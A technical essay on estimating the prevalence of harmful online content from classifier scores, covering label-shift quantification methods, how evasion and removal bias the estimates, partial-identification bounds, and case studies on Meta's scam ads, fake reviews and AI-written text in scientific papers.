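EM needs calibrated scores because it treats each score as the probability that an item is harmful. A score is calibrated if, among items that score 0.9, 90% are harmful. With balanced training data, a score of 0.9 implies that such content is nine times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. If only 75% of those items were harmful, the correct ratio would be three. Suppose the classifier is overconfident throughout, and the true probabilities for the five items are 0.75, 0.50, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.25. With these probabilities, EM would settle at about 7%, instead of the 22%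 it reaches with the overconfident scores.

The scores must be calibrated for the training distribution, and π must come from that same distribution. Wu and Resnick note that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so an analyst will often have to recalibrate the scores on held-out labels first. Matrix inversion avoids this step because it uses only how often each output occurs in each class.

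### Matching the distribution of scores

A third approach compares whole distributions of scores. The analyst draws one histogram of scores for harmful calibration items and another for harmless ones, then looks for the mixture of the two that best fits the histogram of the target population. For the running example, with three bins, this might look like:

| Score | Harmless items | Harmful items | Target population |
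| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 89.15% |
| Middle | 8% | 15% | 8.07% |
| High (flagged) | 2% | 80% | 2.78% |

A mixture with 1% harmful items fits all three bins exactly. On real data no mixture fits perfectly, so the analyst chooses a measure of distance between histograms and takes the closest mixture. The HDy method uses the Hellinger distance, and DyS generalises it to other distances. KDEy replaces the bins with smooth curves. With only two bins, flagged and not flagged, matching gives the same estimate as the adjusted count. With more bins, a poor fit from even the closest mixture can reveal that the scores within one of the classes are no longer distributed as they were.

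EM is closely related to these methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* cites du Plessis and Sugiyama's proof that EM also follows from minimising a standard measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the observed distribution and the mixture.

### How well do they work?

When label shift holds, all three approaches work far better than classify and count. *An Overview of LeQua 2024*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, reports a competition in which teams estimated the share of positive reviews in each of 5,000 samples of 250 Amazon reviews. The training set had 5,000 reviews, 78% of them positive. Classify and count was off by 8.0 percentage points on average, the adjusted count by 2.6, EM by 2.1 and KDEy by 2.0.

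The adjusted count loses most of its advantage when there are many classes. In another task, with 28 product categories, the average error per category was 1.66 points for classify and count, 1.64 for the adjusted count and 1.34 for EM.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* tested 24 methods on 40 datasets, in more than five million runs, and found that no method was best overall. Median Sweep and DyS were among the best with two classes. With more than two classes, results were generally worse, and a different group of methods did best, including EM and the probabilistic form of matrix inversion.

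These rankings may not carry over to rare harms. The LeQua organisers drew the prevalence of each two-class sample uniformly between 0% and 100%, so hardly any samples resembled a platform where 0.1% of items are harmful. At that prevalence, most samples of 250 would contain no harmful items. The organisers also created the shift by drawing at random from each class, which guarantees that P(x | y) stays the same. The competition can therefore show which method is best under label shift, without testing whether label shift describes a real platform well.

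González and colleagues tested what happens under other kinds of shift. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, with 5,000 reviews for training and 500 in each test sample. Some of their average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Change between training and test | Classify and count | Average score | Adjusted count | EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift: share of positive reviews differs by 50 points | 17 | 16 | 9 | 2–3 |
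| Covariate shift: electronics in training, books in test, half positive in both | 11 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Both: share of books up by 50 points, positive reviews up from 50% to 75% | 9 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EM was the best of these four under label shift and the worst in the pure covariate shift test. In that test, the share of positive reviews hadn't changed, but book reviews got different scores from electronics reviews, and EM treats any difference in scores as a change in prevalence. Averaging the scores without correction worked best there because there was no change in prevalence to miss. When prevalence changed too, averaging became the worst of the four.

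The adjusted count also has some very large errors in the label-shift results. They occurred when only 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive, which left too few examples of one class to estimate its error rate. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the estimated J was below 0.05.

Another experiment changed P(x | y) for the positive class only, by adding or removing positive book reviews, which also changed prevalence. The methods that correct for prevalence (the adjusted count, its probabilistic version, DyS and EM) all got worse. Classify and count and the average score got slightly better, but only because two errors happened to partly cancel. These two methods usually overestimate prevalence when positive reviews become rare, but here the remaining positive reviews were mostly about electronics, which the classifier missed more often. González and colleagues conclude that the corrections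 can make estimates worse when the content within a class changes, and that there is no general way to tell which kind of shift has occurred.

The researchers created concept shift by using different star cutoffs for positive reviews in training and test. Every method's error grew as the gap between the cutoffs widened.

Some methods correct for particular cases of covariate shift. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) adapts KDEy to items linked in a network and reports better results than earlier methods. But the analyst has to know that this kind of shift is present.

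### Two readings of the same scores

Wu and Resnick show how much the choice of assumption matters. In their framework, an analyst labels a sample from a base dataset to estimate the joint distribution of scores and labels, then extrapolates to a target dataset without labeling any of it. To do this, the analyst must assume either label shift, which means each class keeps its distribution of scores, or a stable calibration curve, which means an item with a given score is as likely to be harmful in the target dataset as in the base dataset.

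Covariate shift alone does not guarantee a stable calibration curve. Two kinds of comment can get the same score even if readers find one kind toxic more often. If that kind becomes more common relative to the other, readers will find a larger share of the comments with that score toxic, even though their judgement of each comment has not changed.

In the running example, suppose the flagged share rises from 2.78% to 3.56%. Under label shift, prevalence has doubled from 1% to 2%. If the calibration curve is stable instead, 29% of flagged items and 0.2% of the rest are still harmful, and prevalence has risen only to 1.2%. It is impossible to tell from the flags alone which assumption is right.

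Wu and Resnick simulated both situations, with a strong and a weak classifier in each. They generated 20,000 items for each base and target dataset and labelled up to 2,000 base items. They estimated prevalence in the target dataset by matching score distributions, which assumes label shift, and by averaging calibrated scores, which assumes a stable calibration curve.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
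| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gives a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one the strong classifier is off by three to seven points and the weak one by 36 to 65. Wrongly assuming a stable curve understates changes in prevalence, because the estimate can never leave the range of the curve, while wrongly assuming label shift can exaggerate them until the estimate reaches 0% or 100%.

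They then estimated what share of comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and calibrated it on about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each judged by five crowdworkers. They put toxicity at 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit, but the choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X came out less toxic than Reddit under label shift but more toxic with a stable curve.

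In May 2022 Perspective API changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. The label-shift estimates immediately fell sharply, while the stable-curve estimates, which used a separate curve for each version of the classifier, hardly changed. Wu and Resnick think it unlikely that toxicity itself changed so suddenly, and take this as one reason to prefer the stable curve for toxic comments. That seems reasonable, but this comparison tests the methods against a change in the classifier rather than a change in the content.

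They also suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring whichever assumption makes their estimates agree. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would miss content that causes the same errors in both classifiers. A second labelled sample from one of the target weeks would be stronger evidence because it would show directly which properties stayed the same.

### When prevalence keeps moving

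Platforms usually need to estimate prevalence continuously, a problem known as online label shift. Lipton and colleagues left it to future work but described the main trade-off. Using a longer trailing window reduces sampling error but makes the estimate more out of date.

Suppose the example platform gets 10,000 new items a day. Sampling error in the flagged share produces a standard error of 0.21 percentage points in a prevalence estimate from one day of data, and using a 30-day window reduces this to 0.04. But if prevalence climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over those 30 days, the 30-day estimate on the last day will be about 1.5%, half a point too low. A short window is better when prevalence changes this fast.

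No window reduces the error from the calibration set, which was 0.40 points in the earlier example, because every day's estimate uses the same s and f. That shared error mostly cancels when the analyst compares two days:

θ₂ − θ₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / (s − f)

The false positive rate now affects the estimated change only through J, which is known to within about 2% from the earlier calibration set. Calibration error therefore adds only about 0.02 points of uncertainty to a one-point rise. As long as s and f are constant, a platform can estimate its trend much more precisely than its level.

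### Choosing how much, and choosing what

Label shift can hold even when an opponent chooses how much harmful content to post. A scam ring can run ten times as many ads, or save them all for the weekend, and the estimate will still follow the true prevalence. This is true even if the ring knows exactly how the estimator works, provided it keeps drawing from the same pool of ads.

The estimate fails once the ring chooses what the ads look like. In the earlier example, where harm doubled to 2% and producers halved the classifier's sensitivity, the adjusted count gave 0.97%. Assuming a stable calibration curve instead gives 0.99%. The two estimates nearly agree despite their different assumptions, and both are about half the true figure. A check of flagged items would find nothing unusual, because the classifier flags 27,600 items, of which 8,000 are harmful, so its precision is still 29%. The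 change is among the unflagged items, where the harmful share has risen from 0.2% to 1.2%.

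## How wrong can the estimate become, and what can still be known without new labels?

Suppose a classifier's sensitivity falls from s to s′ while its false positive rate stays at f. The flagged share is now s′θ + f(1 − θ). An analyst who hasn't noticed the change still subtracts f and divides by s − f, which gives

θ(s′ − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.40 multiplies the estimate by 0.38/0.78, or about 0.49. A true prevalence of 1% is then estimated as 0.49%, and a true prevalence of 2% as 0.97%, which is why the adjusted count did not show the doubling of harm in the earlier example.

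If sensitivity then settles at 0.40, the trend becomes usable again, although the estimate stays too low. A further doubling of harm, from 2% to 4%, would raise the estimate from 0.97% to 1.95%. The trend is most misleading while sensitivity is still falling, because the fall cancels out the rise in harm.

If the false positive rate also changes, to f′, the estimate becomes

[θ(s′ − f′) + f′ − f] / (s − f)

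The estimate can be far too high if a tester searches for outputs that trigger the classifier and keeps the ones it flags. Many of these will be harmless outputs that share some feature the classifier reacts to. If the false positive rate f rises from 0.02 to 0.10 as a result and the sensitivity s stays at 0.80, the adjusted count gives 11.2% when the true prevalence is 1%.

At 1% prevalence there are 99 harmless items for each harmful one, so a change of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate f moves the estimate about as much as a change of 10 points in the sensitivity s. Evasion can at worst hide all the harmful items, an error of about one percentage point, but extra false positives can cause a much larger error.

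### What evasion costs

How far sensitivity falls depends on how much people gain by evading the classifier and how much they lose by changing their content. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can change an input before Jury classifies it, but each change subtracts a penalty from Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so Contestant will incur any penalty below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and will choose the successful change with the smallest penalty.

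Suppose the scores of harmful items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier flags everything above 0.2, so s = 0.80. If escaping a flag is worth enough to pay for lowering a score by up to 0.4, every harmful item between 0.2 and 0.6 will slip under the threshold. Only those above 0.6 remain flagged, and s falls to 0.40. Other budgets give:

| Largest affordable cut in score | Sensitivity | Adjusted count when the truth is 1% |
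| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.74% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.49% |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.03% |

How hard a classifier is to game depends on which features it uses. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school that favours applicants with many books at home, because the number of books correlates with success. Parents can buy books that nobody reads. Other features are harder to fake. The paper's experiment uses spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removed a link to malware would defeat the purpose of the message, so a classifier that relies on the link should keep more of its sensitivity once spammers adapt than one that relies on wording.

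In that experiment, a classifier designed to withstand gaming classified individual items more accurately than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But a prevalence estimate is more sensitive to errors in those costs. An analyst could use the model to predict s′ and put the prediction into the adjusted count. If the prediction is 0.40 and the real value is 0.50, a true prevalence of 1% is estimated as 1.26%. If the real value is 0.30, the estimate is 0.74%. So the analyst would have to guess the producers' costs quite accurately.

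In the model, producers make the smallest change that works, so their scores should pile up just below the threshold. In the example, 4,000 of the 10,000 harmful items would sit there, and a sudden excess of items scoring 0.19 would be a sign of gaming. This check only works if producers know where the threshold is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that research on strategic classification usually assumes they know the classifier exactly, then studies contestants who must estimate it from samples. Producers who are guessing would probably leave a safety margin, which would spread out the pile.

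### When the same classifier removes and measures

Sensitivity can also fall when no producer is thinking about the classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful items in one style and 35% in another, and three-quarters of harmful items use the style that is easier to detect, so s = 0.80. The platform removes everything flagged, and producers make next month's items by copying the harmful items still online. The harder-to-detect style accounts for 81% of those items, so s falls to 0.46 the next month, and to 0.36 the month after as the process repeats. If true prevalence before removal stays at 1%, an adjusted count calibrated in the first month will give estimates of 1%, 0.57% and 0.44% in the three months.

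Removing content also distorts any estimate made from what remains. In the earlier example, where the platform deleted every flagged item and the classifier then flagged nothing, the adjusted count is −2.6%, because it still subtracts 2% for false alarms that the platform has already deleted.

Deleting only the highest-scoring items causes the same problem. Suppose the platform deletes 5,000 of the harmful items and 4,950 of the false alarms, and leaves the other flagged items up. True prevalence is then 0.51%, but the flagged share is 1.80% and the adjusted count is −0.25%.

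The analyst can avoid this by recording scores before any removal. If the flagged share at that stage is 2.78% and the estimated prevalence is 1%, the harmful share of what remains after deleting every flagged item is

(1 − s)θ / (1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.01 / 0.9722 = 0.21%

But this figure is even more sensitive to evasion than the adjusted count. If s falls to 0.40 and prevalence before removal is still 1%, 6,000 harmful items survive and make up 0.61% of what users can still see, triple the share before s fell. An analyst who still uses 0.80 will estimate prevalence at 0.49% before removal and 0.10% after it, and the after-removal estimate will be half what it was before s fell.

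### Two platforms with identical scores

Almost no literature under the name "adversarial quantification" addresses whether an analyst could recover the right answer from the new, unlabelled data alone. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) states that nobody had yet discussed applying quantification to monitoring online content. That overlooks Wu and Resnick's estimates of toxic comments, but the paper is right that shifts other than label shift have received much less attention. Research on adversarial classification models an opponent, but usually to label individual items. For example, *Adversarial classification* (2018) estimates the class shares from data that are "clean by assumption". The most useful results come from neighbouring fields, and a simple example shows why many of them give a range instead of a single number.

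Two hypothetical platforms have a million items each. On platform A, 4,872 items are harmful, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the harmful calibration items. On platform B, 10,000 items are harmful. Of these, 4,872 score like the harmful calibration items, but producers have disguised the other 5,128 so well that their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless items.

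Both platforms therefore have 4,872 items with scores typical of harmful content and 995,128 with scores typical of harmless content. The flagged share is 2.38% on each, and the share of items scoring above any other threshold is also the same. But Platform B has twice as much harm, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 0.40.

The adjusted count, EM and histogram matching all give 0.49% on both platforms, which is correct for A but half the true prevalence for B. The histograms fit perfectly on B as well, so the analyst gets no warning. More unlabelled data can't help, because the two platforms would still produce the same scores, and no method that uses only these scores can tell them apart.

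*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a general argument that when a population mixes a known class with an unknown one, the data can fit more than one prevalence equally well. The analyst can reassign part of the known class to the unknown class without changing the mixture. The argument also applies to full content, not only scores, if the disguised items match harmless ones in everything the analyst can observe.

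### The range that remains

The analyst can still work out which prevalences are possible. With a flagged share of 2.38% and f fixed at 2%,

θ = 0.0038 / (s − 0.02)

At least 0.39% of the content must be harmful, which is the prevalence if the classifier catches every harmful item (s = 1). Harmless items alone would produce a flagged share of only 2%, so the extra flags must come from harmful ones. The upper limit depends on how low s could be.

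| Assumed f | Assumed s | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 80% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| 2% | 40% to 100% | 0.39% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 10% to 100% | 0.39% | 4.75% |
| 0% to 2% | 10% to 100% | 0.39% | 23.8% |
| 0% to 3% | 10% to 100% | 0% | 23.8% |
| 2% | No assumption | 0.39% | 100% |

Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst states assumptions that are easy to defend and reports every value consistent with both those assumptions and the data. The lower limit on prevalence depends on how high f could be, and the upper limit depends on how low f and s could be. If f might have risen to 2.38%, every flag could be a false alarm and prevalence could be zero.

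These limits ignore sampling error. With 2,000 harmless calibration items, the standard error of f is 0.31 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.38-point gap between the flagged share and f. The gap would equal two standard errors with about 5,400 harmless items.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used partial identification to bound infection rates early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had been tested, and nobody knew how many infections the tests missed. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were right, that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Under these assumptions, the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and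 51.0% in Italy. Even these very wide ranges implied that at most 8.6% of infected people in Italy had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) objects to the assumption about negative results. If at least 10% of them are wrong, then at least 10% of tested people are infected, even if every test comes back negative. The assumption also prevents the upper limit from falling below 40%. If 10% of tests are positive, the assumption implies a sensitivity between 22% and 53%, which Stoye considers far too low. Stoye instead assumes a sensitivity between 70% and 95%, which doesn't restrict prevalence in advance.

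An analyst can easily make the same mistake with a classifier. Assuming that at least 0.5% of unflagged items are harmful already rules out a prevalence much below 0.5%. It is better to put ranges on s and f.

Content that the classifier never scores, such as some live video, is the platform counterpart to untested people. Suppose 10% of views go to this content and the analyst knows nothing about it. If prevalence in the rest lies between 0.39% and 4.75%, overall prevalence could be anywhere from 0.35% to 14.3%. Assuming that unscored content is no more harmful than scored content would bring the upper limit back to 4.75%. Manski and Molinari could justify their version of this assumption because people usually needed symptoms or contact with a case to get a test. The assumption is harder to defend on a platform, where producers can move to places that the classifier doesn't cover.

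### Relying on the harmless class

The narrower ranges depend on knowing f. There is some reason to trust f more than s, since people who post harmless content usually gain little from changing its score. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) make a similar point about email spam and malware, where attackers adapt rapidly and benign content changes much more slowly. Their method assumes that the distribution of harmless content stays fixed but allows harmful content to change completely.

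The method needs a labelled set of old harmful items and unlabelled samples from the old and new populations. One classifier learns from the old data how likely each old unlabelled item is to be harmless. Weighting the items by those probabilities produces a stand-in for the harmless class. Another classifier then learns to separate this stand-in from the new sample. As long as harmless content hasn't changed, if a phrase is common in the new sample but was rare in old harmless content, the difference must come from harmful items.

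An analyst could use this to update a classifier without new labels, but it doesn't determine the prevalence. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the prevalence as known, although they also describe a way to estimate it. They note that if both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

Estimating prevalence is known as mixture proportion estimation. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies a case with labelled examples of normal items and an unlabelled sample that may also contain something new. Here, the normal items are harmless content. The analyst finds the largest share of the population that could be harmless, and the rest must be harmful. As *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains, this largest share is the smallest ratio, over all kinds of content, between how common that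 content is in the population and how common it is among harmless items.

In the three-bin histogram used earlier, 90% of harmless items have low scores. On platforms A and B, 89.59% of all items have low scores. If more than 89.59/90, or 99.54%, of the population were harmless, harmless items alone would produce more low scores than the analyst observes. So at least 0.46% must be harmful, which is a slightly better lower limit than the 0.39% from flags alone.

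Lin and Long (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive a formula that gives the same limit for any single threshold. In the notation used here, it is

θ ≥ (p − f) / (1 − f)

One method trains a classifier to separate the known class from the mixture, then uses its scores to estimate the highest lower limit that the data support. On platforms A and B, even the best choice can't raise the limit above 0.49%.

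This limit equals the true prevalence only if no portion of the harmful class looks just like harmless content. Blanchard and colleagues call this condition irreducibility. Platform A can satisfy it, but platform B can't, because 51% of its harmful items have typical harmless scores. Garg and colleagues' estimator relies on a related condition, that some range of scores contains almost only the known class. They found such ranges in standard image and text datasets, but nobody had made those images and texts to evade a classifier.

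*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* makes the opposite assumption, that only the target class is known. This suits its example of counting malaria mosquitoes with a sensor, but it suits scam ads much less well because scammers have reason to change their ads to avoid being counted.

The false positive rate can change for several reasons, and small changes matter. Suppose harmless posts about an election make up 1% of harmless content, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of them. If their share triples to 3%, the overall false positive rate rises from 2% to 2.36%, even though the classifier still flags each kind of post at the same rate. If true prevalence is 1%, the adjusted count rises to 1.46%. The false positive rate falls when ordinary users avoid trigger words, as in the earlier example. When the measured party is the developer of an AI model, the same training can change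 the style of both the model's harmless and harmful answers, so there is little reason to treat f as the more stable rate.

### Content from a class nobody has seen

Some label-shift methods allow for a small amount of content that fits neither class. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, add an unknown class to the population and test whether estimates for the known classes remain accurate. They do not expect inverting a confusion matrix to be particularly robust, because the classifier has to assign every item to a known class and so counts the unknown items in those classes.

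Matching distributions with a Gaussian kernel can work better. The kernel's measure of similarity fades quickly with distance, so unusual items have little effect on the match. The version that Dussap and colleagues recommend also lets the shares of the known classes add up to less than one. In their simulations with five known classes and up to 30% contamination, this method was clearly the best when the unknown class lay far from the others, but it was not protected against contamination when the unknown class lay among them.

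A new kind of scam unlike anything in the calibration set might therefore show up as a share of content that doesn't fit any known class. But a scam that imitates honest ads would be close to the harmless class, so the method would tend to count it as harmless. Producers who want to avoid detection therefore have good reason to imitate honest ads.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) proves a guarantee that covers any kind of unknown class, including ones close to the known classes. It applies to maximum likelihood estimation, which is what EM computes. With perfect calibration and a very large sample, the squared error is at most the contaminated share divided by a constant that depends on how well separated the classes are. Even if that constant were 1, contamination of 0.5% would allow an error of 3.5 percentage points in a two-class estimate. Actual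 errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is too loose to be of much use for a harm with a prevalence of 1%. Lecestre leaves the stronger, adversarial form of contamination for future work.

### A limit on every classifier

A better classifier might catch the disguised items, but the total variation distance between the harmful and harmless classes limits how well any classifier can separate them. This distance is the largest amount, across all possible sets of content, by which the share of harmful items in the set exceeds the share of harmless items in it. It is 0 if the classes have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

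The content that a classifier flags is one such set, and its difference is s − f, which is Youden's J. So J can't exceed the total variation distance, whatever the classifier's design, training data or threshold.

Disguise reduces this distance. Suppose the distance was 0.90 before disguise, and the disguised items on platform B match harmless ones in all the content available to the classifier. Since 51% of harmful items are disguised, the distance falls to 0.44, and retraining cannot raise J above that. If only their scores match, a new classifier might still separate the disguised items from harmless ones.

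The distance also depends on what information the classifier receives. If an ad's text and images determine whether it is harmful, the classes don't overlap, the distance is 1, and the difficulty is finding a good enough classifier. But a scam ad can be word for word the same as an honest one and differ only in whether the goods arrive. The text can't separate those two ads, though payment records or customer complaints might. Extra information can raise the distance and never lowers it, but a classifier that uses the extra information has its own values of s and f, and measuring its sensitivity to current harmful content requires current labels.

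## What evidence is there that content and companies adapt to the measure?

When the share of content that a classifier flags falls, there may be less harm, the same harm in a form the classifier misses, or a cleanup only of the places being measured. Flags alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the informative cases have another source of evidence, such as a company's internal documents or text that researchers generated with an AI model themselves.

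### Cleaning up what regulators search

In 2024 Japanese regulators judged how well Meta tackled scams by running keyword searches in its Ad Library, which one company document called a "simple test". Meta staff ran the same searches as Japanese users and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to documents that Reuters reviewed, they were managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads and wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. A later memo reported that the searches found fewer than 100 scam ads in the last week of the effort and none in its final four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

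Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 ads in a country, of which 10,000 are scams, and the regulators' usual searches return 1,000 ads, of which 200 are scams. If the platform deletes only those 200, the share of scams in the search results falls from 20% to zero, while the share on the platform falls from 1% to 0.98%. Regulators who relied on these searches would wrongly conclude that the problem had disappeared, even though no classifier had become less sensitive.

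Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. That is true in the example, where the platform loses 200 scams, but the search results make the improvement look fifty times larger than it is. The spokesperson also cited a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year. This is better evidence of a real decline because it doesn't depend on searches, although reports may also have fallen because scams have become harder to recognise.

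Meta then extended the tactic to other countries, using keyword lists meant to mimic what regulators there might type. It also changed the library to show active ads by default, which hid the ones it had already blocked, and to rerun its enforcement checks on any ad that appeared in a new search. The rechecking is the bigger problem for measurement, because searching for an ad makes Meta more likely to remove it. If the extra check catches half of the scams, a regulator who repeats a search will find half as many, while ads that nobody searched for stay as they were. Keeping the search terms secret wouldn't prevent this, because the search itself triggers the check.

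The documents show that Meta cleaned the search results, and Meta defended the deletions in its statement without denying them. The documents don't show how many scams remained in Japan, so scams may actually have declined there as well as in the search results.

Taiwan had a real decline in scam ads after the government required platforms to verify advertisers, but some of the harm moved elsewhere. Meta's delivery system showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, but both the revenue and the harm moved to the remaining countries, according to an internal document from March 2025. An accurate estimate for Taiwan alone would therefore overstate how much the rule reduced harm to Meta's users as a whole.

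The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release of 3 December, describes millions of deceptive ads with billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta didn't properly assess the risk of scam ads or do enough to reduce it. The press release doesn't mention the Ad Library searches, so it neither supports nor contradicts Reuters' account of them. Its figures don't give a prevalence either, because they don't include the total number of impressions. It also says that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting scams, which makes the fall in user reports harder to interpret.

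Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to 159 million ads it had removed in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Removals rise both when detection improves and when more scams arrive, so that number doesn't settle the matter either. Meta can still reply to the Commission before any final decision.

### Fake reviews, calibrated on commissioned fakes

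People who write fake reviews want them to pass as genuine, and human readers do little better than chance at spotting them, so an analyst can't rely on people to label a random sample. For *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012) instead trained a classifier to separate 400 fake five-star reviews of Chicago hotels, commissioned from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for a dollar each, from 400 reviews on real sites, which they assumed were truthful. In an earlier balanced test, a classifier of this kind caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

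They then applied the adjusted count, and a Bayesian version of it, to five-star Chicago hotel reviews on six sites. The Bayesian version put the share of fake reviews at about 6% on TripAdvisor and 2% on Hotels.com. The share seemed to be growing on the two sites where anyone could post, and flat or falling on the four that required a booking.

The estimated levels of prevalence deserve little weight because the researchers measured the false positive rate on 400 reviews drawn at random from each site, all of which they treated as truthful. Suppose 10% of a site's reviews are fake, and the classifier flags 90% of fakes and 11% of truthful reviews. It would flag 18.9% of the site's reviews (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90) and about the same share of the random sample. The researchers would take that share as the false positive rate, subtract it from the site's flagged share, and get zero. They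 would also get zero if 30% of the reviews were fake. Apart from sampling error, the method can only show whether fakes are more or less common at one time than over the whole period. Many of the adjusted counts came out negative, and Ott and colleagues suspected that fakes in the supposedly truthful samples were the cause. The Bayesian version can't produce estimates below zero, but it uses the same samples.

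The trends are more informative, but they depend on the classifier staying equally good at catching fakes. If writers were learning to evade it, the estimates could miss real growth, as in the earlier example where harm doubled while sensitivity halved. The study cannot detect this because its only known fakes were written by Mechanical Turk workers, and it warns that fakes from other sources are likely to differ. The comparison between sites has the same weakness. A booking requirement may deter casual fakers and leave professionals who write more convincing reviews. If so, some of the apparent difference in prevalence would come from a difference in sensitivity.

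When Ott and colleagues left out TripAdvisor reviews by first-time reviewers, their estimate of the share of fake reviews fell from about 6% to 5%. Leaving out second-time reviewers as well lowered it to 4%. The reviewers didn't know about this filter, though, and Ott and colleagues caution that it may not discourage people from posting fake reviews once they know about it.

### Counting AI-written text by its vocabulary

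Researchers studying AI-written text in scientific papers have an advantage over those studying fake reviews, because they can generate as many new examples as they need with a current model. The arithmetic is the same for both, although AI-written text in papers isn't necessarily harmful, since many authors use a model only to polish their English. The positive class is papers that a model wrote or edited, and the classifier is a list of words that models overuse.

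Liang and colleagues treated a body of text as a mixture of human and AI word distributions, much like the histogram matching described earlier. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites their estimate that AI models had substantially modified 16.9% of peer review sentences at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) presents a later analysis of 1.1 million papers, which found a steady increase in AI-modified text up to September 2024, fastest in computer science.

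The weak point of this method is the AI half of the mixture, which depends on the model and prompt the researchers choose. For computer-science abstracts in early 2024, one study using this method estimated prevalence at 18% and another at 35%.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, avoids that choice. It extends each word's trend from before ChatGPT and attributes any excess to AI, which gives a lower limit on the share of abstracts that a model processed. For 2024 the limit was 13.5%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of the word "these". By its old trend it should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, and it appeared in 50%. At least 17% of abstracts must therefore have gained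 the word from a model. Some AI-edited abstracts would have contained it anyway, and allowing for them raises the limit to

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

This is the lower limit (p − f) / (1 − f) from the previous section, with f taken from the pre-ChatGPT trend. Holzwarth and colleagues then look for a set of words so large that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain at least one, which turns the limit into an estimate. They estimate that 89% of biomedical papers had signs of AI writing by December 2025.

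That figure relies on the trend in human writing continuing as before. People may have started to copy the models' style, or to avoid it, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. If imitation had raised human use of "these" from 33% to 38%, the limit based on that word would fall from 25% to 19%.

### What happened to "delve"

In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked the monthly frequency of such words in abstracts on arXiv, a preprint site. Use of "delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, while use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

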